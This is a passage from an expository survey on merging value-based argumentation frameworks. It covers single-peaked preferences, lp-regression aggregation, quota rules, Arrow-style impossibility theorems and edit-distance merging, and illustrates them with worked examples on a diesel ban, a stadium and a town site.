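The best-known pattern is *single-peakedness*. Rankings are single-peaked if one can arrange the values on a line so that each member likes them less as she moves away from her favourite in either direction. For example, the line might run from self-reliance through family loyalty and national solidarity to global fairness. A member who puts national solidarity first must rank family loyalty above self-reliance. She can place global fairness anywhere below her favourite, because it lies on the other side of it.

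The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s why this helps. If an odd number of members line up by their favourite values, the middle member's favourite beats any value to its left, because she and everyone further right prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning works for values to its right. The group ranks that favourite first, removes it from the line, and repeats the process for the next place, which produces a complete ranking without a cycle.

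Pairwise majority then meets all of Arrow's other conditions, and the collective graph depends only on the members' graphs. But single-peakedness is restrictive. With four values, any given line allows only 8 of the 24 rankings. The diesel panel's rankings don't fit on any line. When three values lie on a line, a single-peaked ranking cannot place the middle one last of the three, but each of the three experts places a different value last among the economy, fairness and the environment. The original panel still avoids a majority cycle, so single-peakedness is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding one.

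Political candidates may line up from left to right, but it is less clear that values do. Discussion might help. Abia Alonso and colleagues point to research suggesting that people who deliberate without fully agreeing can still come to agree on the core concepts, which makes their views easier to combine. But this does not show that they would agree on how to arrange the values along a line.

### Numbers instead of ranks

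Another approach asks members how strongly they prefer one value to another. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, represent each comparison by a grade between 0 and 1. A grade of 0.75 for the environment over the economy means a fairly strong preference for the environment, and 0.5 means indifference. Their method looks for the collective grades that minimise this distance:

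*U*ₚ = ( Σᵢ *w*ᵢ Σⱼₖ | *P*ᵢ(*j*, *k*) − *P*(*j*, *k*) |ᵖ )^(1/*p*)

Here *P*ᵢ(*j*, *k*) is member *i*'s grade for value *j* over value *k*, *P*(*j*, *k*) is the collective grade, and *w*ᵢ is the member's weight in the decision. The number *p* ≥ 1 controls how much large disagreements count. Statisticians call this kind of minimisation *ℓp-regression*, and existing algorithms solve it for any such *p*.

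Three settings of *p* are easy to calculate by hand. With *p* = 1, the method adds up the distances, and the collective grade is a median. With *p* = 2, it squares the distances before adding them, and the grade is the weighted mean. As *p* grows, the largest distances dominate. At *p* = ∞, only the largest distance counts and the weights no longer matter, so for a single comparison the collective grade is halfway between the members' highest and lowest grades.

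Suppose three members give *v*1 over *v*2 a grade of 0.6 and two give it 0.1. The median is 0.6, so the group ranks *v*1 higher, as the majority mildly prefers. If the group uses the mean (0.4) or the midpoint (0.35) instead, it ranks *v*2 higher because the minority's preference is stronger.

Lera-Leri and colleagues call *p* = 1 utilitarian and *p* = ∞ egalitarian, and illustrate the choice with survey data from 34 European countries. Each country's grade for religiosity over permissiveness is the share of its people who consider religion important. They stress that this is a simplified illustration and not a finding about European values. At *p* = ∞ the collective grade is 0.58, halfway between the highest grade, Georgia's 0.94, and the lowest, the Czech Republic's 0.22. The other 32 countries could change their grades to anything between those two without changing the collective grade.

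A follow-up paper, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), adds results for other settings. With countries weighted by population, the grade for religiosity is 0.444 at *p* = 1, 0.495 at *p* = 2 and 0.521 at *p* = 3. The collective preference therefore flips between *p* = 2 and *p* = 3, even though the individual preferences stay the same.

With only two values, this data cannot produce a cycle. With three or more, a cycle is possible because the formula treats each pair separately and does not require the collective grades to be consistent across pairs. Suppose that, after Expert 2's swap, each diesel expert gives a grade of 1 to the value they rank higher in a pair and 0 to the other. The mean grade is then two thirds for fairness over the environment, for the environment over infrastructure, and for infrastructure over fairness, which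 is the same cycle as under pairwise majority.

Lera-Leri and colleagues also apply the method to ordinary rankings, and this version does order the values. It uses positions instead of grades, comparing each value's position in the members' rankings, where 1 is the top, with a collective position that may be a fraction. The next table shows this version applied to the original diesel panel.

| | Positions given by Experts 1, 2 and 3 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 2 | *p* = ∞ |
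|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Fairness | 3, 3, 1 | 3 | 2.33 | 2 |
| Environment | 4, 2, 2 | 2 | 2.67 | 3 |
| Infrastructure | 2, 4, 4 | 4 | 3.33 | 3 |
| The diesel ban | | accepted | rejected | rejected |

At *p* = 2 the method ranks values by their average position. With equal weights this is equivalent to the Borda ranking, so it has the same problem with opinions that don't affect any member's graph. At *p* = 1 the panel ends up with Expert 2's ranking and accepts the ban. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe this setting as the best outcome from the majority's point of view, but the resulting ranking puts the environment above fairness, while two of the three experts do the opposite.

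The egalitarian setting (*p* = ∞) has a different weakness. It can tie all the values in a large and varied group, because somebody is likely to put each value first and somebody else to put it last, which gives every value the same midpoint. In 2020 a Dutch municipality asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices. From the answers of 795 people, researchers estimated how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. At *p* = 2 the average position of cost-effectiveness was 2.14 and that of nature was 2.53, with the other three nearly tied at about 2.9. At *p* = ∞ all five were at exactly 3, the middle position.

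If the merged ranking ties all the values, every attack succeeds, and a group like the diesel panel is back in the deadlock it faced before it considered values.

Giving each value a single weight avoids both cycles and fractional ranks. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) uses weights that add up to one, although its main aim is to let people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Averaging the weights always produces an order, apart from ties. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules whose only input is rankings.

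With numerical weights, the result still depends on more than the defeat graphs. In the five-member debate, suppose three members weight *v*1, *v*2 and *v*3 at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the other two at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. On average, *v*2 beats *v*1 by 0.38 to 0.28. If the two had chosen 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 instead, *v*1 would win by 0.36 to 0.34, even though they still rank *v*2 above *v*1 and so have the same defeat graphs. This change is easier to defend than the Borda result, since the weights directly express how much people care about *v*1 and *v*2. But averaging assumes that 0.4 means the same to everyone, and people who have never put a number on fairness may find it hard to choose between 0.3 and 0.4.

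Abia Alonso and colleagues give guidelines for choosing *p* and also suggest changing what the distance measures. Under their principle of *minimal decision divergence*, the group chooses the value system whose decisions differ least from those that the members' own value systems would produce. They present this as a direction for research, but it is easy to apply to the stadium example, where all three councillors reject the stadium but the Borda ranking leads to building it. Any ranking that puts at least one of health, the economy and the environment above sport leads to rejecting the stadium, as every councillor wants. The council would choose one of these rankings and could use it to justify the decision. Several rankings would do equally well, though, and the principle does not determine whether the council should tell the stadium's supporters that it was rejected for the sake of health,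 the economy or the environment.

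## What happens when the defeat graphs are merged instead?

A group can merge its members' value rankings only if it knows them. Some members may not want to disclose theirs. Others may never have ranked their values, even though they can tell immediately whether an objection convinces them. On an online debating platform, an analyst may have only the participants' posts, which show what each thinks of an attack but not why.

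In all these cases the group still has defeat graphs to work with. Merging them with a quota rule is simple, since it only requires counting the supporters of each attack. But because the rule doesn't depend on values, it can return a graph that no ranking of the values would produce.

### Three plans for one site

Suppose a town owns a vacant site and three councillors are considering a clinic (for health), a park (for the environment) and a market hall (for the economy). The site has room for only one, so each plan attacks the other two, making six attacks in total.

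| | Ranking | Successful attacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | health, environment, economy | clinic on park, clinic on market, park on market | clinic |
| Councillor 2 | environment, economy, health | park on market, park on clinic, market on clinic | park |
| Councillor 3 | economy, health, environment | market on clinic, market on park, clinic on park | market |

The clinic's attack on the park, the park's on the market and the market's on the clinic have two supporters each. The other three attacks have one each. The result depends on the quota.

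| Quota | Attacks that remain | What the council accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all six | any one plan, with no reason to prefer it |
| 2 | clinic on park, park on market, market on clinic | nothing |
| 3 | none | all three plans |

A quota of one leaves the council where it started, with each plan a preferred extension on its own and the grounded extension empty. With a quota of two, the attacks form a ring of three, in which only the empty set is admissible. A quota of three is worse, because the council approves three projects for a site that can hold one. All the councillors know that the plans are incompatible, but they disagree about which plan defeats which, so no attack is unanimous and the merged graph contains no attacks.

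None of these graphs comes from a strict ranking. In the first, the clinic and the park defeat each other, which happens only if health and the environment tie. The second would require health to rank above the environment, the environment above the economy, and the economy above health. In the third, neither the clinic nor the park defeats the other, so health and the environment would each have to rank above the other.

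Merging the rankings does not identify a best plan either, because the Borda rule gives every value three points. But once the council applies a tie-breaking order, it has a ranking and carries out exactly one plan.

### Why quota rules fail

Changing the quota cannot solve this problem in general. Lisowski and colleagues prove that for any quota, there is some framework and some group whose members all submit defeat graphs of that framework, but whose merged graph is not a defeat graph of that framework.

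The proof uses a ring with as many arguments as members, in which each argument promotes its own value and attacks the next. Each member keeps one attack, different from everyone else's, and cancels the rest. This position is coherent because a ranking of the values produces it. For example, a member keeps only the first argument's attack on the second by ranking the first argument's value highest and then going backwards round the ring, which puts the second argument's value last.

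Each attack now has one supporter. If the quota is two or more, as it is for any fixed percentage once the group is large enough, every attack disappears, and only a circular ranking could cancel the whole ring. The proof leaves out a quota of one, but the same ring covers that case because all the attacks then survive, which would also require a circular ranking.

Majority voting fails only for some groups. If the number of members is odd, the majority keeps an attack between arguments with different values exactly when most members rank the attacker's value higher. The merged graph therefore fits a ranking unless the majority preferences form a cycle in which every comparison affects some attack. The diesel panel's majority preferences formed a cycle after Expert 2's swap, but its merged graph still fit a ranking because there was no attack between an infrastructure argument and a fairness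 argument. The objection that subsidised electric cars would overload the power grid would add such an attack, and the majority would keep it. The panel would still reject the ban, but its merged graph would no longer fit any ranking.

In some debates, the majority preferences that matter cannot form a cycle, whatever the members' rankings are. This holds if drawing a line between every two values whose arguments attack each other creates no loop. The stadium debate meets this condition, since every attack in it is between sport and another value. But avoiding cycles does not guarantee an outcome the members want. In that debate, the merged graph fits a ranking and the council still builds a stadium that nobody wants.

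Lisowski and colleagues combine their result about quota rules with Endriss and Grandi's theorem that a rule is a quota rule exactly if it is anonymous, independent and *monotonic* (additional support never causes the group to drop an attack). They conclude that any rule that always merges defeat graphs into a defeat graph must violate at least one of these three conditions.

Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, list six conditions for the same characterisation, including *neutrality*, which requires a rule to treat all attacks alike. Without neutrality, a rule could require two supporters for one attack and five for another, but the ring argument relies on a single quota. Another theorem by Lisowski and colleagues also covers rules with several quotas, if those rules keep every unanimous attack.

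### Arrow's theorem for graphs

That theorem concerns rules that only have to merge defeat graphs of a shared framework. If such a rule is unanimous and independent, and always returns a defeat graph of the same framework, it is a dictatorship.

The proof uses a framework like the one for the vacant site, with three values, one argument for each value, and attacks in both directions between every two arguments. Each of the six possible rankings of the values produces a different defeat graph, so a member's graph determines her ranking. A rule that always merges such graphs into another graph produced by a ranking can therefore be used to merge rankings, by converting them to graphs, merging the graphs, and reading the collective ranking off the result.

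The conditions on the rule for graphs carry over to the rule for rankings. If everybody ranks health above the environment, the clinic defeats the park in every graph, so it must also defeat the park in the merged graph, and the group ranks health higher. If the success of that attack in the merged graph depends only on who supports it, the collective order of the two values depends only on how each member orders them. By Arrow's theorem, the rule for rankings then has a dictator, and the rule for graphs has the same one.

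The group therefore has to give something up either way. The Borda and Kemeny rules, which merge rankings, can depend on opinions that the defeat graphs don't show. A unanimous and independent rule for merging the graphs avoids this, but unless it is a dictatorship, it sometimes returns a graph that fits no ranking.

Lisowski and colleagues mention *representative-voter* rules as one way to guarantee a graph that fits a ranking. Such a rule returns one member's graph, for instance the one closest to the others' graphs. Which member it selects depends on the profile, so nobody is a dictator, but the rule is not independent. On the diesel panel, Experts 1 and 2 disagree about two attacks, and each of them disagrees with Expert 3 about four. Experts 1 and 2 therefore tie as the most representative, but one rejects the ban and the other accepts it.

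### Can rankings explain the graphs?

All this assumes that the members' own graphs come from rankings over one shared framework. If the group has only the graphs, it has to check this assumption. Airiau and colleagues call a profile of graphs *rationalisable* if some framework, some assignment of values to its arguments and some ranking for each member would together produce exactly those graphs.

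The group can do this without knowing the original attacks. Since a ranking can only cancel attacks, the shared framework must contain every attack that at least one member reports. Adding others would only give the members more attacks to cancel. So it is enough to combine all the reported attacks and check each member's graph against the result separately.

If nobody has fixed the value labels, the best chance of success is to give each argument a value of its own. Airiau and colleagues let members leave some values uncompared, in which case an attack between their arguments succeeds. A member's graph then passes if it meets three conditions:

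- It contains only attacks from the shared framework.
- The attacks that she cancelled do not form a cycle.
- She has not kept an attack that leads from the start of a chain of cancelled attacks to its end. If she cancelled *a*'s attack on *b* and *b*'s attack on *c*, she ranks *c*'s value above *b*'s and *b*'s above *a*'s, so she must also cancel any attack of *a* on *c*.

A defeat graph is harder to explain if the ranking of values must be strict and complete. Suppose that *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c*, and *a* attacks *c*, and a member cancels only the last of these attacks. If she may leave values uncompared, she can rank *c*'s value above *a*'s and compare neither with *b*'s. She cannot explain her graph with a complete ranking, because the two attacks she keeps would put *a*'s value above *c*'s. A computer can run either version of the check quickly, even for a large debate, whether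 or not the value labels are fixed in advance.

Passing the test may not mean much when every argument can have its own value. In a shorter account of their work, Airiau and colleagues remark that people usually reason about a fairly low number of social values, so an explanation with only a few values is more believable. But such an explanation is also harder to find, because the general problem is NP-complete when the limit on the number of values is three or higher.

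They show this by translating a known hard problem, colouring the dots of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked dots share one. The dots become arguments and the links become attacks in a fixed framework. For every two arguments, there is a member who knows only those two and reports no attack between them. If the framework contains an attack between them, she must have cancelled it, which she can do only if the two arguments promote different values. The values therefore correspond to the colours. The proof needs members who know different arguments, and Airiau and colleagues left open in 2016 whether the problem is as hard when everybody knows the same ones.

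A failed check can be useful. Suppose one participant says *a* defeats *b*, another says *b* defeats *a*, and a third says neither defeats the other. No ranking can cancel both attacks, so the third participant must differ from the others in more than her ranking. Airiau and colleagues suggest that a debating platform could detect this as it happens and ask her whether she really sees no attack. She may have understood one of the arguments differently.

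### What the merged graph preserves

Someone who only wants to know what the group accepts has little reason to care whether a graph fits a ranking. Chen and Endriss studied properties more closely related to what is accepted, and asked whether the merged graph has such a property when every member's graph has it. Two years later, their *Preservation of Semantic Properties in Collective Argumentation* extended and strengthened the results, which the table summarises.

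| What every member's graph has in common | Which rules preserve it |
|---|---|
| A given set is conflict-free | every rule that adds no attack without a supporter |
| A given set is admissible | among quota rules, only a quota of one |
| A given set is a stable extension | a quota of one does |
| A given set is the grounded extension, or a complete or preferred one | only dictatorships |
| A given argument is acceptable | only dictatorships |
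| Every preferred extension is stable | only dictatorships |
| The grounded extension is not empty | only rules that give some member a veto |
| There are no cycles | only rules that give some member a veto |

The dictatorship entries apply to rules that are unanimous and independent and never add an attack that no member supports. They hold for debates with at least four arguments, or five for complete and preferred extensions. The veto entries apply to independent and neutral rules in debates with at least as many arguments as members. The answer for acceptable arguments is the same under every semantics that Chen and Endriss considered.

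In these results, members can submit any graphs, which need not be derived from values. The positive results therefore apply to defeat graphs too, but the negative ones might not, since a profile that causes problems may be one that no rankings could produce. Chen and Endriss name value-based frameworks as a topic for future work.

Unanimous verdicts are just as easily lost even when the graphs come from rankings, at least under quota rules. One example has a proposal, an objection to it and two replies to the objection, each promoting a different value. The table lists each member's values, naming each value by the argument that promotes it.

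| | Ranking | Successful attacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | reply 1, objection, proposal, reply 2 | reply 1 on objection, objection on proposal | proposal, both replies |
| Member 2 | reply 2, objection, proposal, reply 1 | reply 2 on objection, objection on proposal | proposal, both replies |
| Member 3 | proposal, objection, reply 1, reply 2 | none | all four |

All three audiences accept the proposal. The objection's attack on it succeeds for two of them, but each reply to the objection succeeds for only one, so a majority vote keeps the objection's attack and drops both replies. The group therefore rejects a proposal that every member accepts. Even so, the merged graph fits any ranking that puts the objection's value first.

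A quota of one would save the proposal here, but it can lose a unanimous verdict in other cases. Suppose each reply faces an objection of its own, and Members 1 and 2 each find only the objection to the other's reply convincing. If these two members merge their graphs with a quota of one, both replies are defeated, so the original objection stands and the proposal, which both members accept, is rejected.

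Chen and Endriss's theorem also covers rules other than quota rules. An independent rule that treats all attacks alike can be described by a list of winning coalitions, the sets of members whose support is enough to keep an attack. Preserving acceptable arguments has two consequences for this list.

The first step is to split the group into two parts. Everybody agrees that the objection defeats the proposal, but one part thinks only reply 1 defeats the objection, and the other thinks only reply 2 does. Since everybody accepts the proposal, the group has to keep one of the replies' attacks. So however the group is divided in two, one of the parts is a winning coalition.

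Second, the overlap of two winning coalitions must also be a winning coalition. Suppose everybody agrees that *d* attacks *b*. One winning coalition adds *b*'s attack on *c*, and another adds *c*'s attack on *d*. Together, the three attacks form a ring in which *c* is not acceptable, but those who belong to both coalitions also think that a fourth argument, *a*, attacks *b*, which defends *c*. Everybody therefore accepts *c*. The group keeps the attacks of both coalitions, so to accept *c* it must also keep *a*'s attack, which only the overlap supports.

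The rest is similar to the proof of Arrow's theorem. If a winning coalition has at least two members, then for any one of them, either she wins alone or everybody else forms a winning coalition. In the second case, the overlap of the two coalitions is a smaller winning coalition without her. Repeating this produces a dictator.

The second step requires members whose graphs contain a ring of three attacks, and a strict ranking produces such a graph only if the three arguments promote the same value. The proof therefore leaves open whether some independent rule could work for a value-based group. It could not be a quota rule, because quota rules fail even on graphs that come from rankings.

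The positive result about stable extensions is useful to a value-based group because, without same-value cycles, each member's verdict is a stable extension of her defeat graph. If all members accept exactly the same set, that set is also a stable extension of the graph merged with a quota of one. In the stadium example, this quota keeps all three objections' attacks, and the stadium is not built.

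But the set may not be the only stable extension of the merged graph. Suppose two members rank three values in opposite orders, and the argument for the middle value attacks, and is attacked by, the arguments for the other two. Both members accept the two outer arguments and reject the middle one. With a quota of one, all four attacks survive, so the middle argument on its own becomes a second stable extension and the grounded extension is empty.

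### Vetoes and cycles

Each member of a value-based group gets a definite verdict because her defeat graph has no cycles, so it seems natural to keep cycles out of the merged graph too. Chen and Endriss report that Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari showed in 2008 that *qualified majority* rules do this. These rules keep an attack if a majority supports it and no member with a veto rejects it. The merged graph has no cycles because it contains only attacks that each member with a veto accepts, and her own graph has none.

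Chen and Endriss show that if there are at least as many arguments as members, a neutral and independent rule can guarantee a merged graph without cycles only if some member has a veto, meaning that this member belongs to every winning coalition. If nobody has a veto, we can choose winning coalitions, at most as many as there are members, so that no member belongs to all of them. When each of these coalitions supports a different attack in a ring, no member accepts the whole ring, but the group does.

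Tohmé, Bodanza and Simari had made a similar claim without requiring neutrality. Chen and Endriss give a counterexample with two members and two arguments. Their rule accepts one attack if at least one member supports it, and the reverse attack only if both do. No member has a veto over every attack, yet the rule never creates a cycle, because that would require a member who accepts both attacks.

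For a value-based group, a veto only partly solves the problem. Suppose the town council votes by majority and gives Councillor 1 a veto. She blocks the market's attack on the clinic, but the clinic's attack on the park and the park's attack on the market remain. This removes the cycle, and the council reaches a definite verdict, which is to build the clinic and the market on the same site. But the resulting graph, like the graph without any attacks, fits no ranking.

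Chen and Endriss stress that their results concern only simple rules, especially independent ones. Distance-based rules can guarantee that the merged graph has chosen properties, but they are not independent, and computing the graph can be too slow for large debates.

### From graphs to rankings and back

Lisowski and colleagues propose a third method, which combines the other two. The members submit only their defeat graphs, and for each graph the group uses the shared framework to infer a ranking that fits it. The group then merges these rankings, for example with the Borda rule, and derives the collective defeat graph from the result. Airiau and colleagues suggested nearly the same method in 2016, using the Kemeny rule, for profiles that pass their test. They advise against the method if the test fails, since the inferred rankings would not describe what the members disagree about.

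The collective graph always fits a ranking, and nobody has to disclose her own. But a graph may fit several rankings, and Lisowski and colleagues call the rule for choosing among them a *justification selection*. In their example, Expert 2 has two possible rankings. Under the Borda rule, one leads the diesel panel to reject the ban, and the other, with their tie-breaking order, leads it to accept the ban. The panel's decision then depends on how the selection orders fairness and infrastructure for her, although she has never expressed an opinion on their order.

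The example works only if D, the objection that electric cars need too many new charging stations, does not attack C, the subsidy for artisans. Such an attack would be plausible, since a subsidised car is of little use to an artisan who cannot charge it, but it is not among the eight in the debate. If it were included, it would fail when Expert 2 ranks fairness above infrastructure and succeed when she ranks them the other way round. The two rankings would then produce different graphs, and the selection could not swap one for the other.

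The framework is also ambiguous, because the same graphs may fit several frameworks that differ in their value labels or in attacks that every audience cancels. Lisowski and colleagues prove that, with at least four values, the result can be the same for all of these frameworks only if the rule that merges the rankings is a dictatorship or violates unanimity. The proof is similar to the one about interpretation independence.

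Their solution is to fix the framework and the selected rankings in advance for every possible profile of graphs. The method then counts as an ordinary rule for merging graphs, and it inherits unanimity, anonymity and independence from the rule for merging rankings if that rule has them. Because of Arrow's theorem, that rule rarely has independence. Anonymity also requires the selection to treat identical graphs the same way, whoever submits them, which the definition of a justification selection does not guarantee.

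Fixing the selection in advance makes the method predictable but doesn't make the chosen rankings more accurate. When there are few possibilities, a group could instead calculate the result for every profile of rankings that fits the submitted graphs. If all the results agree, the choice of profile makes no difference, and if they differ, the group knows which comparisons are missing. On the diesel panel, asking Expert 2 whether she ranks fairness above infrastructure would be enough.

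## How are frameworks merged when members see different arguments or attacks?

The methods for value-based groups assume that all members start from the same arguments and attacks, but real groups often don't. One councillor may have read a report that her colleagues haven't, and two councillors may disagree about whether one argument attacks another. Each member then submits her own framework, which may include arguments nobody else has heard of, and the group has to build a common one. *On the Merging of Dung's Argumentation Systems* (Coste-Marquis, Devred et al., 2007) proposes a method for doing this.

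### Why voting and pooling fail

Suppose one member knows only the diesel ban (A) and the objection about charging stations (D), and another knows only that objection and the reply that the city can build the stations (E). The first accepts D and the second accepts E, so the ban gets no votes. Yet together they know that E attacks D and D attacks A, so E defends the ban. Coste-Marquis and colleagues reject voting on the members' extensions because one member may know an argument that defends another member's argument, as in this case.

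Pooling all the arguments and attacks would save the ban, but it gives too much power to anyone who reports an attack. If one member sees an attack between two arguments, the pooled framework contains it, even if 999 other members know both arguments and see no attack between them.

If a member knows two arguments but her framework has no attack between them, she has judged that neither her evidence nor her reasoning supports one, and the group should count that judgement. If she doesn't know one of the arguments, she has no view on the attack for the group to count.

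### Filling the gaps

The method therefore first expands each member's framework to include every argument that any member has raised. The result is a *partial framework*, which records an attack, a non-attack or ignorance for each ordered pair of arguments. A member keeps all her original judgements. For pairs that include an argument new to her, she could reject the new argument, accept it or record her ignorance.

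Coste-Marquis and colleagues concentrate on *consensual expansion*, a policy in which the member trusts the others more. She adopts the view of those who know both arguments if they agree with one another, and records ignorance if they don't. If nobody knows both arguments, she records a non-attack. That default is risky because a conflict between two arguments can easily go unnoticed if nobody has compared them.

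### Finding the closest frameworks

The next step is to find ordinary frameworks, without ignorance, that are as close as possible to the partial ones. The *edit distance* between two frameworks is a sum over all ordered pairs of arguments. A pair adds 1 if one framework has an attack where the other has a non-attack, 0.5 if only one of them records ignorance, and 0 if they agree.

The group then combines a candidate's distances to the members. It can add them up, or it can use *leximax*, which compares candidates by their largest distance first, then by their second largest, and so on. The sum favours the majority, while leximax is meant to avoid leaving any member far from the result.

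One of their examples has the same structure as a version of the diesel debate in which the city can afford only one remedy. Both members know the ban (A), the subsidy for artisans (C) and the charging stations (E). Only Member 1 knows the artisans' objection (B), and only Member 2 knows the objection about missing stations (D). As before, B and D attack A, C attacks B, and E attacks D. Member 1 would spend the money on the subsidy, so for her C attacks E. Member 2 would spend it on the stations, so for her E attacks C. Member 1 accepts A and C, and Member 2 accepts A and E.

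After consensual expansion, the members disagree only about whether C attacks E and whether E attacks C. Five arguments allow more than 33 million frameworks, but the ones closest to the members' frameworks must preserve everything that nobody disputes, so only four need to be compared.

| Attacks between C and E | Distance to Member 1 | Distance to Member 2 | Sum | Preferred extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
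| both | 1 | 1 | 2 | {C, D} and {B, E} |
| none | 1 | 1 | 2 | {A, C, E} |
| C on E | 0 | 2 | 2 | {C, D} |
| E on C | 2 | 0 | 2 | {B, E} |

All four candidates tie under the sum. Leximax keeps the first two, because it ranks being at distance one from each member above being at distance two from one member and zero from the other. A third member who knew only A and C would not break the tie, because she would be ignorant about both disputed attacks and therefore at distance one from every candidate.

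Because of the expansion, the ban survives in only one of the four frameworks, even though both members accepted it. Once Member 1 learns about the missing charging stations, her framework becomes the third in the table, and she rejects the ban because the money for the stations has gone to the artisans. Member 2 changes her mind for the mirror-image reason. As Coste-Marquis and colleagues point out, members can all accept an argument for a bad reason, such as not knowing what attacks it.

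The framework that does accept the ban is an odd compromise because it contains no attack between C and E, which implies that the city could pay for both remedies. Neither member believes this. The edit distance counts the two directions of attack separately, so it doesn't reflect the members' agreement that the remedies conflict. The method allows the group to correct this by requiring every candidate to contain at least one attack between C and E. That constraint removes the framework that accepts the ban, and the ban fails in all the others.

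### What to do with a tie

Coste-Marquis and colleagues interpret a set of tied frameworks as uncertainty about the group's position. The group needs another rule to reach a verdict, and the researchers suggest accepting arguments that are acceptable in all the tied frameworks, in at least half of them, or in at least one.

Leximax keeps two frameworks. If an argument counts as acceptable when some preferred extension contains it, then C and E each pass the strictest test across these two frameworks, but not as a pair. The ban passes the middle test only because of the framework in which the city can afford everything.

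Some ties do not affect the preferred extensions. In another of their examples, two frameworks have the same total distance of 6.5 and differ only in one attack, which does not change those extensions.

*Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) merges the graphs of two people in conflict without choosing among nearby frameworks. The graphs contain support as well as attacks, and arguments have numerical strengths. The merged graph keeps each person's reasoning separate, so one can trace an argument to whoever contributed it. A possible agreement counts as common ground if its supporters in the merged graph are stronger than its attackers. Whether it counts therefore depends on how one measures strength. The main result covers only two people, or two parties whose members think alike.

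### What should a merging method guarantee?

If all the members know the same arguments, they can skip the expansion. The sum method then amounts to a majority vote on each attack, with a tie wherever the group splits evenly. This makes the sum method easier to compare with other methods.

In *Argument Aggregation* (2012), Dunne, Marquis and Wooldridge adapted a list of axioms from social choice theory for this purpose. Besides anonymity, it includes:

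- *Non-triviality*: the merged graph has at least one extension that is not empty. The weak version requires this only if every member's graph has one.
- *Decisiveness*: the merged graph has exactly one extension, and it is not empty. Again, the weak version applies only if every member's graph meets the same standard.
- *Unanimity* and *majority*: the result includes whatever all members, or more than half of them, agree on. Each axiom has separate versions for attacks, extensions and accepted arguments.
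- *Closure*: the result contains no attack, extension or accepted argument that is absent from every member's view. The strictest version requires the merged graph to equal some member's graph.

In *On the Aggregation of Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), which extends a 2015 conference paper, Delobelle, Konieczny and Vesic tested six methods against these axioms. They added *identity*, which requires the group to keep a graph if everyone submits that same graph.

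Two of the methods minimise the edit distance to the members' frameworks, one combining the distances by sum and the other by leximax. Another is a version of the qualified majority rule, in which certain members have a veto. The paper introduces the remaining three, which weight each attack by its number of supporters. When there are several extensions, these three methods compare them by the weight of their attacks on one another. The basic version uses every reported attack. The second does too, but if no argument is acceptable, it deletes the lightest attacks until one is. The third does the same after discarding attacks without a majority.

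| Requirement | Sum | Leximax | Qualified majority | Basic weighted method | Other two weighted methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Weak non-triviality | no | no | grounded only | no | yes |
| Weak decisiveness | no | no | grounded only | no | no |
| Keep unanimous attacks | yes | yes | no | – | – |
| Keep majority attacks | yes | no | no | – | – |
| Add no new attacks | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
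| Keep unanimous verdicts | no | no | no | no | no |
| Keep majority verdicts | no | no | no | no | no |
| Identity for extensions | yes | yes | no | grounded only | grounded only |

"Grounded only" means the method meets the requirement under the grounded semantics but not the others. A dash means the requirement does not apply, because the weighted methods return sets of arguments rather than a graph.

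The qualified majority rule can drop even a unanimous attack because this version requires an attack to have more support than its reverse. If everyone thinks two arguments attack each other, the two directions tie and the rule deletes both attacks.

Leximax can reject the majority's graph however large the majority is. Suppose 99 members think that *b* attacks *a*, and one thinks that *a* attacks *b*. The majority's graph is at distance two from the dissenter's, while a graph with both attacks, or with neither, is at distance one from every member's. Leximax therefore returns those two graphs, which doesn't settle whether either attack holds.

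Delobelle and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is fully satisfactory, but that some of the axioms demand too much. They would drop decisiveness, since most semantics allow several extensions, and they don't think a group must preserve a unanimous verdict. In their example, which resembles the stadium debate, each member rejects an argument because of a different attack. They argue that the group can treat each attack as an individual error, since every other member disputes it, and accept the argument.

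This is convincing when the members disagree about facts. If 99 out of 100 engineers see no flaw at a given point in a design, the hundredth may well be wrong. But the councillor who rejects the stadium because of noise ranks health above sport and the others don't, so she has made no mistake that they could correct.

For methods that focus on attacks, Delobelle and colleagues still require anonymity, weak non-triviality and identity. They also require the group to keep unanimous and majority attacks, add no new ones, and never drop an attack because it has gained support. The sum method meets all of these except weak non-triviality.

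No method can meet all of these requirements. Suppose *a* attacks *b*, *b* attacks *c* and *c* attacks *a*, and each of three members sees a different two of these attacks. Each member accepts two arguments. A majority sees each attack, so the group must keep all three and may not add any others. But no argument is acceptable in the resulting ring. The same problem can arise in a value-based group, because each member's graph follows from a strict ranking of values.

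### Merging extensions and rebuilding the graph

Another approach, which Delobelle, Haret and colleagues present in *Merging of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, is to select the sets of arguments that best represent the members' extensions, and then construct one or more graphs that have exactly those sets as extensions. The group can constrain what it accepts, for example by requiring that it approve exactly one plan for a site.

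They adapt nine postulates from the study of how to merge beliefs expressed in logic:

- The result satisfies the constraint, and there is a result whenever the constraint can be satisfied.
- If all the members share some extensions that satisfy the constraint, the result consists of exactly those.
- The order of the members and the wording of the constraint make no difference.
- When two members merge extensions that all satisfy the constraint, the result may not include an extension of one member without including an extension of the other.
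- If two subgroups have some selected sets in common, the combined group selects exactly those.
- If the group tightens the constraint and some of the selected sets still satisfy it, the new result consists of exactly those.

Their *representation theorem* describes every method that meets the postulates. For each profile, such a method orders all possible sets of arguments from most to least plausible, allowing ties, and selects the most plausible ones that satisfy the constraint. The ordering must put the sets that all members share at the top, treat any two members even-handedly, and respect agreement between subgroups. Conversely, choosing such an ordering for each profile always produces a method that meets all nine postulates, so designing a method means choosing these orderings.

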